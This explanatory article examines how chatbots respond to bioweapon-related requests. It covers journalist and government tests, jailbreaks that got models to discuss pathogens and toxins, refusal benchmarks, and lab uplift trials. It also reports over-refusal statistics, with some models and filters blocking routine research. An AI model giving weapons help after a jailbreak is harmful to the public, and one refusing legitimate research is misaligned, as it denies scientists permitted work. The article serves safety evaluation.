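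Around the time of LBC's test, the nonprofit CivAI was showing officials in Washington an app that got older chatbot models to explain how to produce two pathogens. Users could ask for more detail on any step with one click. A journalist who saw the app wrote in TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* that the models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that he could not tell whether the instructions would work. CivAI said that independent biologists had found the instructions "by and large correct", but TIME did not name these biologists or describe what they checked.

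Google replied that it does not allow such use and could not verify CivAI's research without seeing it. It added that an expert should assess the prompts and answers. Anthropic had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and judged it to be below the company's threshold for danger. Both companies have strengthened the safeguards on newer models, so the app is poor evidence of what a user of their latest products would get.

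CivAI had given about two dozen private demonstrations to lawmakers' offices, congressional committees and national security officials. One of its founders said that senior staff in one congressional office were shocked, because an AI company's lobbyists had told them two weeks earlier that guardrails prevented this behaviour. The demonstration contradicted that claim whether or not the recipes worked.

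### The transcripts shown to the New York Times

The New York Times' April 2026 article drew on more than a dozen conversations that scientists provided, some of whom AI companies had hired as testers. David Relman, the Stanford microbiologist, had tested an unreleased chatbot for its developer the previous summer. He told the paper that it answered questions about production and release, including some he hadn't thought to ask. He found this so disturbing that he went for a walk to clear his head. The developer added some safeguards after his test, but Relman considered them insufficient.

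Esvelt supplied transcripts from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. He sometimes pretended to be someone else, but often he asked as a scientist interested in virology. A scientist in the Midwest, who feared for his career and stayed anonymous, supplied an 8,000-word answer from Google's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. In its own test, the Times used a standard jailbreak to get ChatGPT to discuss the virus at the centre of Esvelt's 2023 demonstration. The Star reports the developers' replies to these cases.

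| Product | What it did | Developer's reply |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Refused to make a calculation about release, then made a similar one | OpenAI: this did not "meaningfully increase" anyone's ability to cause harm |
| ChatGPT, after a jailbreak | Discussed the virus from the 2023 demonstration | OpenAI: the company regularly monitors for jailbreaks |
| Gemini | Compared pathogens that could harm livestock, and answered a question about transporting a weapon | Google: its biologists found the information public and harmless, and the model was an earlier one |
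| Deep Research | Gave instructions for producing a virus | Google: its newest models would refuse |
| Claude | Gave a recipe for a new toxin against rodents | Anthropic: plausible text is very different from what someone would need to act |

Google rejected the finding but also acted on it. Its spokesperson said its newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" requests, including the one for virus instructions. Google also said, as did OpenAI and Anthropic, that the chats lacked the detail someone would need to do harm. Both statements can be true if Google refuses such requests as a precaution, though a reader may wonder why the newest models had to refuse if the chats were harmless.

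The dispute over Claude's recipe is harder to settle. There is no sign that anyone made the toxin, so each side was relying on expert judgement. Esvelt said that a biologist could fairly easily adapt the toxin to people. Anthropic's Alexandra Sanderford disagreed. She acknowledged that AI posed risks, and said that Claude already refused biology questions aggressively enough to block some legitimate ones.

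The Times had seven specialists in virology and biosecurity read the transcripts. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the ideas for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, the bioweapons expert, said he took the logistical advice seriously because experienced attackers may struggle less with making a virus than with turning it into a weapon. Other reviewers pointed to research on how AI could be misused. The article does not give each reviewer's verdict on each chat, so readers can't tell how far the seven agreed.

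Some of those involved had interests that could have affected which transcripts reached the public, though this doesn't make the transcripts less genuine. The Times was suing OpenAI over copyright, as its article disclosed. Esvelt had consulted for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he has campaigned for years for tighter control of synthetic biology.

### How testers' choices affect the results

Testers naturally publish their most alarming results. Esvelt has questioned chatbots for years, and the Times did not report how many conversations the scientists held for each one they shared. Twelve alarming answers would suggest a careless developer if they came from 20 conversations and a fairly careful one if they came from 5,000, but the transcripts could be identical. Such transcripts would disprove a claim that the safeguards always work, but they could not show whether one company's safeguards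 are better than another's or have improved over time.

Expert testers can also make a chatbot look more capable than it would be for a beginner. They can spot errors and steer the chatbot towards a better answer, so the transcript contains some of the expert's knowledge as well as the chatbot's. OpenAI made a similar complaint about the attack plans that GAO, the US government's auditor, obtained in its test, and wanted GAO to make clear which details came from ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO's investigators had combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience.

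Relman's account is a partial exception, because he said the chatbot raised points he had not asked about. An expert could learn something from such a chatbot too. But he was testing an unreleased product, and developers sometimes give testers a version with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI did with Kahn, so the public may never have had access to a chatbot that would give those answers. The Wall Street Journal's report on ordinary users' conversations, summarised in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, is a better guide to what non-experts get.

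None of these tests had a control group of people working without a chatbot, so Kahn's question about whether GPT-4 was more dangerous than Google remained open. The NBC and LBC tests did compare rival chatbots. If Claude and ChatGPT refuse a request that Grok answers, Grok's developer can hardly argue that nobody knows how to build a chatbot that refuses it. But such a comparison needs enough attempts to rule out chance. GAO tried only one scenario on each chatbot, and agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare them.

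Expert reviews reduce some of these problems, but journalists could organise them better. Batalis read ten answers from a model that had helped produce 243 forbidden ones, and NBC did not explain how it chose those ten. The reviewers in these tests also apparently knew that they were reading chatbot answers to questions about weapons, which could have made them more alarmed or more sceptical. A stronger review would mix the chatbot's answers with textbook passages and deliberately flawed instructions, and ask experts to judge them all without knowing the source of each.

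Experts may also mean different things by a correct answer. CivAI's biologists approved the steps they read, while Batalis thought that mostly correct steps would fail together. They were reading answers from different models, so both judgments could be right. But someone trying to produce a pathogen needs the whole procedure to work, and reviewing the steps separately does not show whether it would.

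### What testers keep secret

Confidentiality agreements like Relman's let a developer have an expert try a dangerous version of a product without the results spreading. They also protect the developer's reputation. Relman can say publicly that the new safeguards were insufficient but can't name the product, so nobody else can test whether he is right, and customers don't know whether they are using it. The 2023 testers whom Gaulkin contacted did not disclose their specific tests either. John Burden, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, warned that internal testing can put organisations under pressure to "shove things under the rug", although he praised OpenAI for publishing as much as it did.

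Journalists and other independent testers decide for themselves what to withhold, based mainly on what an attacker could reuse. NBC named the vulnerable models but withheld its jailbreak because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed it. The Times left out the name of Relman's pathogen and other specifics at his request, since he feared inspiring an attack. Esvelt considered some of his chats too dangerous to share. LBC named Grok and the weapons it had asked about but printed none of the instructions. GAO was the most cautious and did not reveal which chatbot had produced which plan.

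When OpenAI published its own experts' findings in 2023, it printed examples of prompts and answers about disinformation and hate speech, but few about weapons. Sarah Shoker, who led that part of the testing, said she wanted to inform "good-faith readers without informing bad actors".

How much protection this gives depends on what is already public. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1238*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, describes NBC's jailbreak as publicly documented. NBC wrote only that people had documented thousands of jailbreaks. If NBC's was among them, an attacker could have found it, but only after trying many others. NBC's article made that search more worthwhile by confirming that at least one jailbreak worked.

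Secrecy also makes a finding harder to check and act on. Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. Google made much the same point about CivAI. Testers can avoid this problem by giving the developer the full record and the public only a summary. Independent experts should see the full record too, since otherwise the public has to decide whether to believe the tester or the company.

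Some testers have doubts about publishing their findings. Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that the agency held a "rigorous internal debate" about releasing its findings, but that silence would have been like "putting your head in the sand". Esvelt and other scientists worry that articles could guide attackers, but they hope public scrutiny will push companies to make their products safer. Esvelt argued that the companies can't fix the problems unless experts warn them. He could give those warnings privately, however, and Anthropic did adjust Claude's filters over one agricultural threat he had raised. The better argument for publishing is that lawmakers and customers also need to know, and a private report to the company doesn't reach them.

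Publishing an article may do harm even if it contains no useful detail. Ghionis's worry about fluent answers also applies to news reports, because a headline about chatbots that build weapons can make the task sound easier than it is. Journalists can limit this by reporting experts' doubts as prominently as their alarm. LBC included Milnes's view that knowledge is no substitute for capability, and NBC included Batalis's view that the instructions would probably fail.

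Testers also have to decide when to publish. Waiting for a fix protects the public from copycats, but it could let a slow developer delay the story indefinitely. NBC published about two months after OpenAI's August call for reports, while the jailbreak still seemed to work. Waiting longer would have done little about the two open-weight models, since OpenAI could not fix copies that people had already downloaded.

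## What systematic measurements of refusal found

A press test can show that a chatbot gives forbidden answers, but rarely how often. Researchers measure this with a refusal benchmark, in which they put each of a fixed set of questions to many models several times and score every answer by the same rule. Because the questions are fixed, every model gets the same test, and testers can't publish only their most alarming conversations. Repeating each question can reveal a model that refuses nine times and answers the tenth.

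The result still depends heavily on the questions. GPT-5 refused all 20 of NBC News' attempts to jailbreak it. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) asked the same model 398 high-risk biology questions ten times each, without a jailbreak, and it refused only 73.4% of the time. At that rate, it would have about one chance in 500 of refusing 20 independent questions in a row (0.734²⁰ ≈ 0.002), so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. NBC's journalists asked about weapons, whereas many of the BioTIER questions concern research with legitimate uses, and some place the dangerous request inside a longer research scenario, which makes it harder to recognise.

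### What counts as a refusal

Researchers also have to decide which answers count as refusals. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, sorted answers into five classes. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to their dual-use requests divided as follows:

| Kind of answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Full help | 16.2% |
| Partial help, with caveats | 64.3% |
| Deflection to a different or narrower task | 10.6% |
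| Outright refusal | 6.4% |
| No usable response | 2.6% |

Weidener and colleagues put Gemini's refusal rate at 17.0%, counting both outright refusals and deflections. Counting only outright refusals would lower the rate to 6.4%, while also counting partial help as refusal would raise it to 81.3%. Like Gemini, half of the 18 leading models in the study refused fewer than half of the dual-use requests but gave partial help with at least a tenth of them.

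An answer can also open with a refusal and then give technical details. In *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) ignore the refusal in such cases. They tested five models with 480 requests designed to get past safeguards. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed detailed information in 9.2% of its answers and Qwen 3.7 Max, a Chinese model, in 64.0%. Complete procedures were much rarer, at under 6% for every model and 4% for Qwen, so Qwen's failure rate depends heavily on whether detailed information counts as a failure or only a complete procedure does.

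These scores don't measure whether the information was correct. Software graded most of the answers, and the researchers checked mainly that it applied their rules consistently. Zhu and colleagues' program agreed with human graders on 91.2% of a sample of 250 answers. The three models that graded the BioTIER answers agreed with one another about 96% of the time.

### Dangerous questions asked openly

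BioTIER comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Massachusetts. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 questions. They thought a chatbot should refuse to answer 249 of them for nearly everyone, and another 149 for everyone except verified scientists. The other 144 are harmless, although some come close to dangerous subjects.

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers. Refusal rates on the 398 high-risk questions ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best open-weight model, OpenAI's oss-120b, refused 47.1%.

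Models from the same company differed almost as much. Claude Sonnet 4 refused only 28.1% of the questions, while the newer Sonnet 4.6 refused most of them. An older model that takes over blocked requests may therefore be less strict than the newer one.

A high average refusal rate can also hide a serious gap. A single subject, which SecureBio keeps secret, accounted for 42–45% of the high-risk questions that the four strictest models answered instead of refusing. Most of the 52 models answered every question on it. Even products that refuse nearly everything else would rarely refuse questions on that subject.

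One company's strictness protects the public less if a person can ask another company's model. The least strict model answered 379 of the 398 high-risk questions, and combining six models raised the total only to 388. Some of those answers may have been poor, since weaker models tend to refuse less. The Next Web, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that when researchers at the technology company Cisco tried to break the safeguards of 15 models, their success rate ranged from 8% to 88% depending on the model.

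Over-refusal was much less common in BioTIER. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. The main exceptions were Claude models, particularly Sonnet 4.6 (76.3%) and Opus 4.7 (78.7%). Nearly all the harmless questions these two refused were close to dangerous subjects.

### Why routine research drew more refusals than hidden hazards

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of research tasks, produced very different results. It tested AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them read files and use tools over many steps. Fourteen specialists wrote 107 tasks, of which 61 are routine analyses adapted from published research. The other 46 are fictional "red-team" tasks that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard that becomes clear only from the accompanying data.

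The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They ran some of the models in two agent programs, which made 16 combinations of model and program, and gave each combination every task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks, which contained a hidden hazard. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks. This difference grew as the organisms involved required stricter laboratory containment, up to the third of four levels. There were too few tasks at the highest level to tell whether the trend continued.

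Wintermute and colleagues think the safeguards respond more to the wording of a request than to the biology. The routine tasks were full of words such as "pathogen", while the specialists had written the red-team tasks to avoid obvious warning signs. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, not from the models. For example, GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%.

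The researchers' other evidence is that combinations that refused many routine tasks also refused many red-team tasks (r = 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). They take this as a sign that the wording triggers both kinds of refusal. But the same correlation would appear if some companies were more cautious about biology than others, whatever their filters detect. A better test would change only the wording of a task.

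The evidence about filters is stronger, because a filter that blocks a request before the agent opens the data can't be reacting to a hazard in the data. But the benchmark's design produces much of the reversal. It compares harmless tasks that sound dangerous with dangerous tasks that sound harmless, so any safeguard that relies on wording will do badly. The result does not show that chatbots are generally more likely to help with dangerous work. When BioTIER questions openly asked for dangerous information, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of them, compared with 23.7% of the harmless questions.

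RefusalBench suggests that dangerous words only partly explain refusals. When the subject was an ordinary human protein, Claude models refused 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme but only 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure. Neither kind of request named a dangerous organism, so Anthropic's safeguards must also have responded to the type of task. Weidener and colleagues did not test paraphrases, and they acknowledge that the safeguards may have detected the type of task from the wording. Software that sorted the refusals by reason labelled 2,218 of Claude's 2,223 "safety policy", which suggests a standard filter more than a judgement about each case.

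Wintermute and colleagues hoped that models would do better if they could examine the biology before deciding, so they asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of red-team tasks, compared with 13% when they were given the task to do. But GPT-5.5 also rejected 20% of the routine tasks, up from 4%, in addition to those its filter blocked. The small improvement may therefore come partly from rejecting more tasks of every kind. The researchers call the finding preliminary because the filters blocked so many tasks that the agents had few left to judge.

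The study's researchers have some interest in looser filters. Most of those with a listed employer work for American Wetware or LatchBio, two biotechnology companies. Patrick Boyle of American Wetware describes using leading models for bioengineering in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*: "my daily experience is one of frustration". This interest doesn't make the measurements wrong, but outsiders can't easily check them. The researchers published only two of the 107 tasks because the rest could be misused.

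### Whether a high refusal rate means a safer model

Weidener and colleagues argue that ranking models by refusal rate is misleading, because a model can score highly by refusing everything. Their benchmark, RefusalBench, has 47 groups of three requests. Within each group, the requests are for the same protein-design work on three targets: an ordinary human protein (benign), a protein from a more dangerous organism (borderline), and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms (dual-use). In May 2026, the researchers sent all 141 requests to each of 19 models five times.

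They measured how well each model told the requests apart with a statistic called Youden's J:

J = refusal rate on dual-use requests − refusal rate on benign requests

A model scores 1 if it refuses every dual-use request and no benign ones, and 0 if it refuses both kinds equally often, for example by refusing everything or nothing.

| Model | All requests refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J |
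|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |

Kimi refused the most requests of any model but hardly distinguished between them. Grok ranked seventh in overall refusals but had the highest J. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 23 requests that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and 21 of these were benign. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request, so the change made Claude less useful to researchers without blocking any more of the most dangerous requests.

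The researchers are right that a refusal rate alone is a poor measure of safety, but J is also flawed because it treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful answer as equally bad. Suppose Grok 4.20 and Opus 4.6 each receive 1,000 benign and 1,000 dual-use requests. At the rates in the table, Grok refuses 30 benign requests and fails to refuse 183 dual-use ones, while Opus refuses 333 benign requests and all the dual-use ones. Opus does better overall if failing to refuse a dual-use request is more than about 1.7 times as bad as refusing a benign one (303 ÷ 183 ≈ 1.7).

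Real users send far more benign requests than dangerous ones. If benign requests were 1,000 times as common, answering a dangerous request would have to be about 1,700 times as bad as a wrongful refusal for Opus to do better. Someone worried about a pandemic might accept that tradeoff, but someone designing cancer drugs might not.

The ranking also depends on which requests count as dangerous. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 further requests that explicitly seek harm and have no legitimate purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of these, although it usually gave at least some help when a controlled organism or toxin came up in ordinary research. When the 15 requests replace the dual-use requests in the formula, Gemini's J rises from 0.13 to 0.92 and it moves from eighth place to second.

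Some of the dual-use requests may not warrant refusal. One asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be the starting point for a treatment. RefusalBench counts a refusal as a success. BioSecBench-Refusal includes a very similar task among its routine work, about a snake toxin and based on antivenom research, and counts a refusal as hindering science. A developer could therefore improve its score on one benchmark with a change that worsens its score on the other.

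### How common over-refusal is

The three benchmarks give very different estimates of over-refusal, even for the same model. GPT-5.5 refused no more than about 2% of the harmless questions in BioTIER, about 44% of the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal, and 57.9% of the benign requests in RefusalBench.

The most likely reason is that the benchmarks test different kinds of work. BioTIER's harmless questions are mostly short and conceptual, like those a student or a curious member of the public might ask. The other two benchmarks consist largely of detailed research work, such as designing proteins. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls over-refusal a minority problem for most models. That may well be true for people who ask general questions, but a protein designer could encounter over-refusal every day. Refusals are also more disruptive for people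 using agents, because one blocked step can stop the whole job.

### Google's model and other results that have aged

In April 2026 the New York Times mentioned a new report that, according to The Star, found Google's latest model worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biology prompts. The article did not name the report, and similar published studies match it only in part.

*Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (Richter, 2026) appeared that month and was critical of Gemini 3 Pro. Richter, of Binghamton University, gave four chatbots 11 requests containing a hint of harmful intent, not all of them about biology. By his notes, Gemini missed the hint in eight, Meta's Muse Spark in six, and Claude and ChatGPT in two each. He then held four longer conversations about weapons, but only with Gemini, so they can't show that it was worse than the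 other chatbots. His test was also small, and he alone judged the responses.

BioTIER is closer to the Times' description, but SecureBio published it in July. It does support the criticism of Google, at least for a few weeks. Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models in May and again on 2 July, with the same high-risk questions and the same grading:

| Model | Refused in May | Refused on 2 July |
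|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Gemini went from last place to second. In May none of its refusals came from a filter outside the model, but by July almost all of them did, so Google had apparently added one. Gemini still answered nearly all the harmless questions, which suggests that a developer can sometimes block many more dangerous requests with little effect on ordinary users. Grok and GPT-5.5 became less strict over the same weeks. All four models kept their names, so customers would have had no obvious sign of the changes.

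In an earlier comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse, including biological weapons, more readily than its own models or OpenAI's o3 did. The companies had switched off some external safeguards for the tests, so the results describe the models more than the products people were using.

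Newer models have since replaced nearly all of those in these studies. The newest Claude model in BioTIER and BioSecBench-Refusal was Opus 4.8, and the newest OpenAI model was GPT-5.5. Anthropic has since released Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra. Zhu and colleagues tested two later models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but these also came before GPT-6 Astra. The old scores are a poor guide to the responses a subscriber would get today, but they still matter where a company keeps older models available.

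Models were still answering high-risk questions late in the year. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, gives results for 13 models on BioTIER's high-risk questions. Beam had the second-highest refusal rate, at 64.6%, so at least 12 of the 13 refused less than two-thirds of the time. Scores for open-weight models will stay relevant for longer because developers cannot fix downloaded copies.

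## Whether the answers would help someone build a weapon

A chatbot's answers to dangerous questions matter only if someone can use them. Some biologists and weapons specialists doubt that a beginner could. Researchers have tested this with exams, planning exercises and one large laboratory trial, and the chatbots appeared far more useful in the exams and exercises than in the trial.

### Why sceptics doubt it

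Sceptics argue, as Google did in defending the Gemini chats, that the information is public. If an attacker can find the same text with a search engine, they say, the chatbot adds only convenience.

Written steps also leave out tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by doing and struggle to put into words, such as telling by eye whether cells are healthy. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills from a mentor and cannot get them by reading.

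Finally, chatbots make mistakes that a beginner may not notice. Sceptics therefore argue that only people who already know enough not to need a chatbot's answers could use them.

### Who the argument leaves out

The dilemma leaves out everyone between the expert and the beginner. A trained biologist may have practical skills and a laboratory but know little about a particular organism, and a chatbot could fill that gap. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London similarly says in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article, that AI used in this way amplifies existing expertise but does not remove the need for it. According to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026), the five worrying cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026 all involved scientists.

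The claim that the information is already public leaves out the work of finding, selecting and explaining it, which a chatbot can do in minutes. The claim may also be going out of date. Anthropic says its Mythos-class models can give guidance beyond what people can usually find online, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

Revill and Jefferson, in a paper on bioterrorism, argue that information and communications technology has partly eroded the barrier posed by tacit knowledge. A video can show a movement that a written protocol can't describe. A chatbot can comment on a photograph of a failed experiment and correct a user's mistakes, although this helps only if its corrections are right.

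### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested these arguments in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Both groups worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The chatbots ran without safety classifiers, so the companies' filters did not limit the group that used them.

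The participants worked on five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, and nobody made anything dangerous. Three of the tasks formed the core series: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The staff set goals but gave no instructions, and participants chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people judging the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

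| Result | With chatbots | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The chatbot group did slightly worse on the core sequence, with one fewer person finishing it. If two more of its members had finished, it would have led by 7.8% to 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the chatbot group's actual completion rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with chatbots cutting a beginner's chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them.

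Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting many more people to complete the core sequence. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group would do so. With so few successes, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that chatbots made a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and lower values, which would mean that chatbots reduced the chance of success. Under the model, the probability of some benefit was about 85%, and a threefold gain on a typical task was unlikely. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they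 had registered in advance.

For the whole core sequence, the same model gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 of 1,000 beginners completed the sequence with the internet alone, matching the trial's 6.6% rate, the model's estimate with chatbots would be about 87, with a plausible range of roughly 45 to 155. Neither developers nor critics can therefore cite this trial as proof of whether chatbots help beginners.

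The signs of help were stronger at individual steps. The chatbot group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, and a larger share of the group reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference in growing cells was statistically significant. However, that comparison excludes people who dropped out, and it was one of several that the researchers made. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes that the results give some confidence that there was no large effect, with signs of a modest one.

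The trial also weakens the argument about hands-on skill, though mostly not because of chatbots. More than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because scientists normally learn it from a mentor. Five of them completed the core sequence without a teacher. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, which suggests that video had already made these skills easier to learn.

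### Whether bad advice or clumsy hands stopped them

Sceptics and their critics can both explain why so few people finished. A better chatbot might help if beginners failed because the chatbots gave them bad advice, but it might not help much if they failed because they lacked manual skill.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tried to separate the two by studying the chatbot group's transcripts and notebooks. They looked at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer before joining them in the laboratory. Of the 60 people who requested materials, Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 as requesting the right ones, but many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four used an unsuitable method.

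That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore up to 41% (12 ÷ 29), compared with 21% (12 ÷ 56) based on the original records. The rate for an average beginner may be lower than 41%, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench.

The sceptics were right that errors stop beginners, at least in 2025. But Rodriguez and colleagues, at SecureBio and the research institute RAND, report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. Their prediction is based only on the models' advice, and people with better advice could still fail in the lab.

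The trial's conditions could have made chatbots look less or more useful than they would be to an attacker. Participants did not have to acquire restricted materials or set up a laboratory, and they never combined the steps into one project. A real attempt would be harder, and a chatbot might or might not help with these extra stages. Participants also had only four hours of training in using chatbots, and 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded an image. However, those who used chatbots more did no better at growing cells, so encouraging people to use them more might not have changed the result.

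In reflections published by the AI testing organisation METR (2026), a member of the trial team says the result surprised most experts and forecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The team member also notes that four new leading models came out during the trial. The trial's findings are about the chatbots of mid-2025, which companies have replaced several times since.

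### What an exam score can stand for

The experts were surprised largely by results on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment failed. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 on questions in their own specialities. Scores have risen since then, and Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 scored 56%, compared with an average of 22.1% for experts.

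The experts' score looks poor partly because of the test's format. Each question requires picking every correct statement from a list of four to ten, and someone guessing at random on a list of four would get it completely right only one time in 16. The experts could search the internet, but they had no chatbot and at most half an hour per question. Their low score is still some evidence against the claim about public information. The answers may well be public, but specialists often could not find and apply them in the time they had.

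The test covers only part of what an attacker would need. The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish. Experts wrote the questions, so each one describes the problem in the right technical terms. A beginner would have to notice that something had gone wrong, describe it to the chatbot and recognise a bad answer.

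*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave such tests to beginners. Its 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. With chatbots, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63–6.87). They also beat experts without chatbots on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Nearly 90% said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the chatbots' safeguards.

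This gain is much larger than the laboratory trial's 1.42, although both studies used models from mid-2025. The two ratios measure different things, but the most likely reason for the gap is that Zhang and colleagues' participants could do all their work on a computer. The chatbots often scored higher alone than with a beginner using them, so a participant could have done well by copying a chatbot's answer without understanding it. In a laboratory, copying an answer is not enough to make an experiment succeed.

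SecureBio helped create the virology test, and its researchers took part in Zhang and colleagues' study and in the reanalysis of the laboratory trial. Much of the evidence that chatbots are becoming more helpful therefore comes from one organisation. The three results are less independent than they appear, though this does not make them wrong.

### What a written plan can stand for

Anthropic's planning study with Claude Opus 4 fell between an exam and a laboratory trial. Beginners had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues report that the model gave them notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release it under stricter safeguards. They also criticise earlier studies of this kind for using very few people, sometimes eight to ten, and for testing one model at a time when a real attacker could combine several.

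A plan shows whether someone can find the right information and put it in a sensible order. This matters because a project with a bad plan may never start. But graders have to judge whether the plan would work by reading it, as the experts who read the journalists' transcripts did, so they may approve a plan that its author could never carry out.

A low score on a written test is therefore more informative than a high one. If a chatbot gives no better advice than a search engine, it probably won't help much in a laboratory either. A high score removes that reassurance but doesn't show that the chatbot would help. According to METR, companies used to rule out risk by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology tests, but models now beat experts on most of them.

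### Anthropic's ratings and its tests with biologists

Anthropic rates its models against two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

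In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though it says it can't be fully confident either way. It judges that the model has not crossed CB-2, but says this is much less clear than it was for earlier models. It also says Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced actors, and could probably speed up an expert team's work on a new biological weapon.

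The strongest evidence that the answers would help came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three expert pairs. The graders estimated that such work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

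Six pairs are too few to support Anthropic's suggestion that the model cancelled out the experts' advantage. If experts and generalists were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). Every pair also used the model, so the exercise can't show how large the experts' advantage would have been without it. The time saved is more impressive, but it is based on the graders' estimate.

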